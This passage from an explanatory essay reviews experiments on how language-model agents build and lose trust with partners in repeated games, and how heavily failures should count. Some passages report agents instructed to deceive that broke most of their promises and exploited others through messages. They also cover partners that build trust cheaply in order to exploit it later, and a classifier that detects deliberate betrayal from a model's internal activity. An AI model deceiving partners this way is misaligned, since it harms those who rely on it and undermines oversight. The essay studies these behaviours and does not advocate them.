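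How closely models resemble people also depends on the game. *Social preferences with unstable interactive reasoning* (2025) found more differences between models and people in repeated trust games than in games played once. *Large language models replicate and predict human cooperation across experiments* (2025) reports that suitably calibrated models reproduce people's average behaviour. However, a model could match the average rate of cooperation without revising its expectations as people do.

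Schubert, Jagadish and colleagues (2024), in *In-context learning agents are asymmetric belief updaters*, estimated separate learning rates for Claude 1.3 after good and bad outcomes. In each of 50 runs, the model chose between pairs of slot machines 96 times, with its earlier results listed in the prompt. The average learning rate was 0.87 when an outcome was better than expected and 0.10 when it was worse. At those rates, an expectation of 0.5 rises to 0.94 after a win but falls only to 0.45 after a loss.

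When Claude also learned what the rejected machine would have paid, it gave more weight to bad news about that machine than to good news. The asymmetry disappeared when the prompt described somebody else as playing. Schubert and colleagues found the same patterns in artificial agents they had trained to earn as much as possible in such tasks, so optimism about one's own choices may be a sensible way to learn in them.

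Slow learning from losses on slot machines may not carry over to partners, because a slot machine can't betray anyone. A habit of repeating choices can also look like slow learning from losses, as it can in human trust games. If the pattern did carry over, an agent would be slow to abandon partners it had picked itself, which is the opposite of what the three-to-one rule assumes.

### Newer models

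In *Strategies of cooperation and defection in five large language models*, Pal, Mallela and colleagues (2026) told each model what had happened in the previous round of a prisoner's dilemma and asked for its next move, 50 times for each possible outcome. When told that they had cooperated and their partner had defected, Claude Sonnet 4, Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-4o and GPT-5 defected every time. Llama 3.3 cooperated 13 times in 50.

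One extra sentence in the prompt could completely change how the models treated their partners. The instruction "Be a saint" made four of the five models always cooperate, whatever the partner had done. An instruction to maximise their own points, which a company might well give to a purchasing agent, made Claude, Gemini and GPT-4o almost always defect. Training also made a difference in Li and Shirado (2025), where models trained to reason at length cooperated less than other models and did less to enforce norms.

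We can learn little about how trust builds up from a single move. *Trust Between AI Agents* (Chen, 2026) measures trust by how often a model pays to check its teammates' work. In its game, four agents need a four-part password to escape from a room. Each knows the answer to one puzzle and can spend a coin to see another puzzle and solve it. A wrong password kills the agent that submits it, but if nobody submits a password, the game eliminates an agent at random. Chen ran three agents on the model under test and scripted the fourth to be reliable or unreliable.

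The table shows the average number of checks per game, leaving out games in which the scripted teammate was wrong.

| Model | No memory of earlier games | Teammate always reliable | Teammate failed in the first game |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.9 | 1.3 | 2.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 5.3 | 2.2 | 2.2 |
| GPT-5.1 | 2.8 | 0.4 | 1.2 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 2.6 | 0.6 | 2.8 |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 1.9 | 1.2 | 2.3 |
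| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 6.2 | 5.7 | 5.2 |

Four of the models checked a reliable team much less, so they do build trust from experience. Their reactions to one early failure differed widely. Gemini 3.1 Pro went back to checking as often as it would with strangers, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 checked no more than it would have without the failure. These averages come from only five or ten runs per condition.

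Chen reports that trust recovered more slowly than it formed and compares this to the human negativity bias. But the experiment compares whole histories, not the effects of one success and one failure, so it doesn't show how much more a failure lowers trust than a success raises it. The order of events also mattered, which it wouldn't for an agent that only counted failures. After two failures in successive games, Sonnet directed 57% of its checks at the scripted teammate, compared with 24% when the two failures were far apart.

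In *From Apology to Action*, Ufeoshi, Di Stefano and colleagues (2026) tested how four models behave after a betrayal by having each model play against a copy of itself. The prompt stated that one copy had just defected while the other cooperated. Both could apologise, and each saw the other's message before making its next move. The table shows how often each copy cooperated when the defector had apologised.

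| Model | Copy that had defected | Copy that had cooperated |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 96% | 66% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 99% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 73% | 76% |
| Mistral Large 3 | 48% | 21% |

These betrayed copies were much more forgiving than the models that Pal and colleagues tested. The apologies may have helped, but the models and payoffs also differed. The models chose when to apologise, so even within this experiment the figures don't show the effect of an apology.

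As of late 2026, no published experiment appears to have compared how much a language model's trust falls after one failure with how much it rises after a comparable success. The ratio of the two would probably differ between models, and between prompts for the same model.

### How accidents ruin cooperation

Even if language models reacted to failure as strongly as people do, their designers would still have to ask whether that is useful. The main argument against it is that well-meaning partners can fail by accident.

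Suppose a buyer's agent and a seller's agent play a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Each earns 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it earns 5 and the other earns 0. Both want to cooperate, but each move has a 5% chance of being the opposite of what the agent intended. At least one such error therefore occurs in about one round in ten (1 − 0.95²).

Under tit-for-tat, each agent copies the other's last move. If the seller's agent defects by accident, the buyer's agent defects in the next round, while the seller's agent cooperates because the buyer's agent had cooperated. The seller's agent then copies that defection, and the two keep taking turns defecting until another accident interrupts them. At any error rate above zero, each cooperates only half the time in the long run. Mahadew and Shock (2026), in *Intention Inference Under Execution Noise*, trace this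 finding to work by Per Molander in 1985.

Two well-known repairs are generous tit-for-tat, which forgives some defections at random (here one in three), and contrite tit-for-tat, in which an agent that has defected by accident accepts the retaliation without defecting in return. The table gives the long-run results at a 5% error rate, calculated from the rules. In the last column, the partner always tries to defect.

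| Rule | Cooperative moves with a copy | Points per round with a copy | Points per round with an exploiter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never cooperate after a defection | 5% | 1.15 | 1.15 |
| Tit-for-tat | 50% | 2.25 | 1.10 |
| Generous tit-for-tat | 88% | 2.86 | 0.80 |
| Contrite tit-for-tat | 91% | 2.90 | 1.10 |
| Always try to cooperate | 95% | 2.95 | 0.20 |

Compared with tit-for-tat, the harshest rule gains 0.05 points against an exploiter and loses more than a point with a well-meaning partner. Contrition looks best overall, since it restores cooperation quickly and gives an exploiter nothing extra. But it only works if the agent knows it defected. An agent that sends the wrong file without noticing will mistake its partner's retaliation for an unprovoked attack, and then only generosity helps. In Jianzhong Wu and Robert Axelrod's 1995 computer tournaments, generosity did well against players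 that had not adapted to errors, and contrition did even better against those that had.

If the models look only at the previous round, the moves that Pal and colleagues recorded imply similar feuds. After one accidental defection, two copies of Claude Sonnet 4 would take turns defecting, as two tit-for-tat players would. Two copies of GPT-4o would both keep defecting. Two copies of Llama 3.3 would have about a one-in-four chance of returning to mutual cooperation in each round.

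A trust score can cause the same breakdown. Suppose each agent closes a tenth of the gap to full trust after a good round and cooperates as long as its trust is at least 0.5. With accidents in 5% of rounds, the result depends on how much trust an accident removes:

- If it removes a tenth, trust settles at about 0.95. Only seven accidents in a row would bring it below 0.5.
- If it removes three-tenths, a three-to-one ratio of learning rates, trust settles at about 0.86. One accident lowers it to 0.60, and the agent still cooperates. A second one straight afterwards lowers it to 0.42. The agent then defects, its partner loses trust in turn, and four rounds later both are defecting.
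- If it removes half, a five-to-one ratio, trust settles at about 0.79. A single accident lowers it to 0.40, and two rounds later both are defecting.

Once both agents defect, each sees almost only defections, so trust does not recover. A three-to-one ratio is not always disastrous, but it leaves much less room for bad luck than equal rates do.

### Apologies between agents

Language models can also explain themselves, which tit-for-tat can't. In *Multi-Level Analysis of Communication in Multi-Agent LLM Games*, Tirapongprasert, Das and Dube (2026) had agents running on Google's Gemma 3 play 30 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma with a 10% error rate. In one game without messages, two agents with no hidden motives retaliated at different times after a defection and ended up defecting in every round. When such agents could send messages, their chance of returning to cooperation after mutual defection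 rose from 9% to 22%.

Agents instructed to deceive used the same messages to mislead others, breaking 84% of their promises to cooperate. In a four-player game about maintaining a shared resource, one deceptive agent among three benevolent ones earned 3.76 points per round without messages and 7.13 with them.

An apology should be harder to fake if the apologiser has to give something up. Ufeoshi and colleagues let agents take on part of their partner's penalty when they apologised. After a betrayal, these apologies led to mutual cooperation when they came from GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, but not when they came from Claude Opus 4.8 and Mistral Large 3.

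### When failures should count for more

The best argument for a heavier penalty is that some partners build trust while little is at stake in order to exploit it later. Such a partner's long record of good behaviour is weak evidence of what it will do when the stakes rise. *DynaTrust* (Li, Hu and colleagues, 2026) therefore gives unsafe actions by software agents much more weight than safe ones, and makes larger updates in critical tasks.

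Deterrence has a limit, though. In the game above, an exploiter gains 2 extra points by defecting once against a cooperative partner. If the partner then defects for two rounds, the exploiter earns 1 point instead of 3 in each, losing 4 points in total. Two rounds of punishment are enough to make the betrayal a net loss, and a longer punishment mostly adds to the damage from accidents. If the betrayal were worth 100 extra points, the punishment would have to last more than 50 rounds, and it would be wiser not to give the exploiter that opportunity.

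Caution also makes sense where a single failure would do great harm, as when an agent can delete a company's only copy of its records. But the designer can handle this by raising the level of trust the agent requires, without making its estimate of the partner too low. Like the driver who avoids a garage that is probably honest, the agent can then refuse to give a partner a risky task but still give it a low-risk one based on the same estimate.

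A heavier weight on failures lowers the trust estimate for every task. *Trust-Gated Capability Control* (2026) also uses a three-to-one weight, which again holds long-run trust in a 90% reliable agent at 0.75. *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) describes a better form of caution. Its trust score is the share of an agent's answers that were correct, but for high-stakes decisions it uses the lower end of a 95% confidence interval for that share. An agent with 19 correct answers out of 20 then scores 0.76, one with 95 out of 100 scores 0.89, and one with 950 out of 1,000 scores 0.93. The score therefore approaches the agent's true accuracy as evidence accumulates, which it would not do under a three-to-one weight.

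### What should set the ratio

Four facts about the setting matter more than any human average:

- **Error rate.** The more often honest partners fail, the less a failure should count. In the earlier example of kept and broken promises, raising the honest partners' failure rate from 5% to 20% would cut the ratio in log-odds from 3.6 to about 1.9.
- **Cost of each mistake.** This should mainly set the level of trust the agent requires before it relies on a partner. It also determines how much punishment is needed to deter a betrayal.
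- **Share of exploiters.** A high share justifies low initial trust and less generosity. Suppose every partner in the 5% example either follows the agent's own rule or always tries to defect. Generous tit-for-tat then earns more than plain tit-for-tat until exploiters make up about two-thirds of partners.
- **Ability to verify.** An agent that can find out why a partner failed doesn't have to punish accidents at all.

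The error rate also affects how to interpret a single defection. If the error rate is 5%, then under Mahadew and Shock's rule an agent that looks at only one round should treat a defection as an accident only if it was already more than 95% sure that its partner meant to cooperate. If it was 98% sure, the probability that the partner meant to cooperate is still 72% after the defection, but if it was 90% sure, the probability falls to 32%. A good record therefore justifies some forgiveness, whereas a simple learning-rate rule reduces trust most for the partners with the best records.

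Checking a partner's moves also has drawbacks. Han, Perret and Powers (2020), in *When to (or not to) trust intelligent machines*, modelled a strategy that checks every move until a partner has cooperated often enough, and then checks only occasionally. If a check reveals a defection, the strategy returns to tit-for-tat. It did better than constant tit-for-tat when checking was burdensome, especially in long relationships of medium importance. In Chen's escape game, the model that never learned to trust did worst in every scenario with an unreliable teammate. Almost all of its deaths came from the penalty for indecision, not from trusting a wrong answer. The game is designed to penalise delay, so such distrust might do less harm where waiting is safe.

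People can sometimes check an artificial partner's internal activity as well as its work. Tirapongprasert and colleagues trained a simple classifier on Gemma's internal activity, and it perfectly separated deliberate broken promises from accidental ones. But only 25 of the 1,261 cases were accidents, and a company dealing with another firm's agent will rarely have access to the agent's internal activity.

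### How artificial partners differ from human ones

Copies of a model can share the same faults. If three independent reviewers each miss 5% of errors, all three miss the same error about once in 8,000 cases. If they are copies with the same blind spot, they could all miss it as often as once in 20. A failure by one copy is therefore evidence about all of them. Copies can also lose trust together. Mahadew and Shock found that mutual cooperation between two agents with the same method for inferring intentions fell abruptly to 25% of rounds when the error rate rose from 10% to 15%. Cooperation did not collapse when the same kind of agent played against a plain tit-for-tat partner, because the partner's rule never changed.

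An update can suddenly change how an artificial partner behaves. After exploiting a cooperative partner, GPT-4o defected again in all of Pal and colleagues' trials, while GPT-5 cooperated in 27 out of 50. Chen limits all claims to specific dated releases for this reason. A record of good behaviour should therefore be tied to a version of a model, not to its brand. The trust score in *Deterministic Conflict Resolution for Shared Memory in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* moves halfway back to a neutral 0.5 for every 30 days without new evidence. That helps with gradual change, but it would be safer to reset the score immediately after a major update.

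Software can also store every outcome unchanged, whereas people's memories of a partner's offences shift with their trust, as Luchies and colleagues found in couples. The same system keeps a separate count for each agent in each field, so an agent's success at coding does not increase trust in its medical answers. It changes the counts only after an outside judge has decided who was right, so they can be no more accurate than the judge's decisions.

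Artificial agents have no fixed human psychology. In *Modeling Earth-Scale Human-Like Societies with One Billion Agents*, Guan, He and colleagues (2025) found that the amounts sent and returned in simulated trust games varied with the language model playing. Pal and colleagues changed a model's whole strategy with one sentence. The operator of an artificial partner can do the same, and an agent that has dealt with that partner for months may not notice the change until the partner first lets it down.
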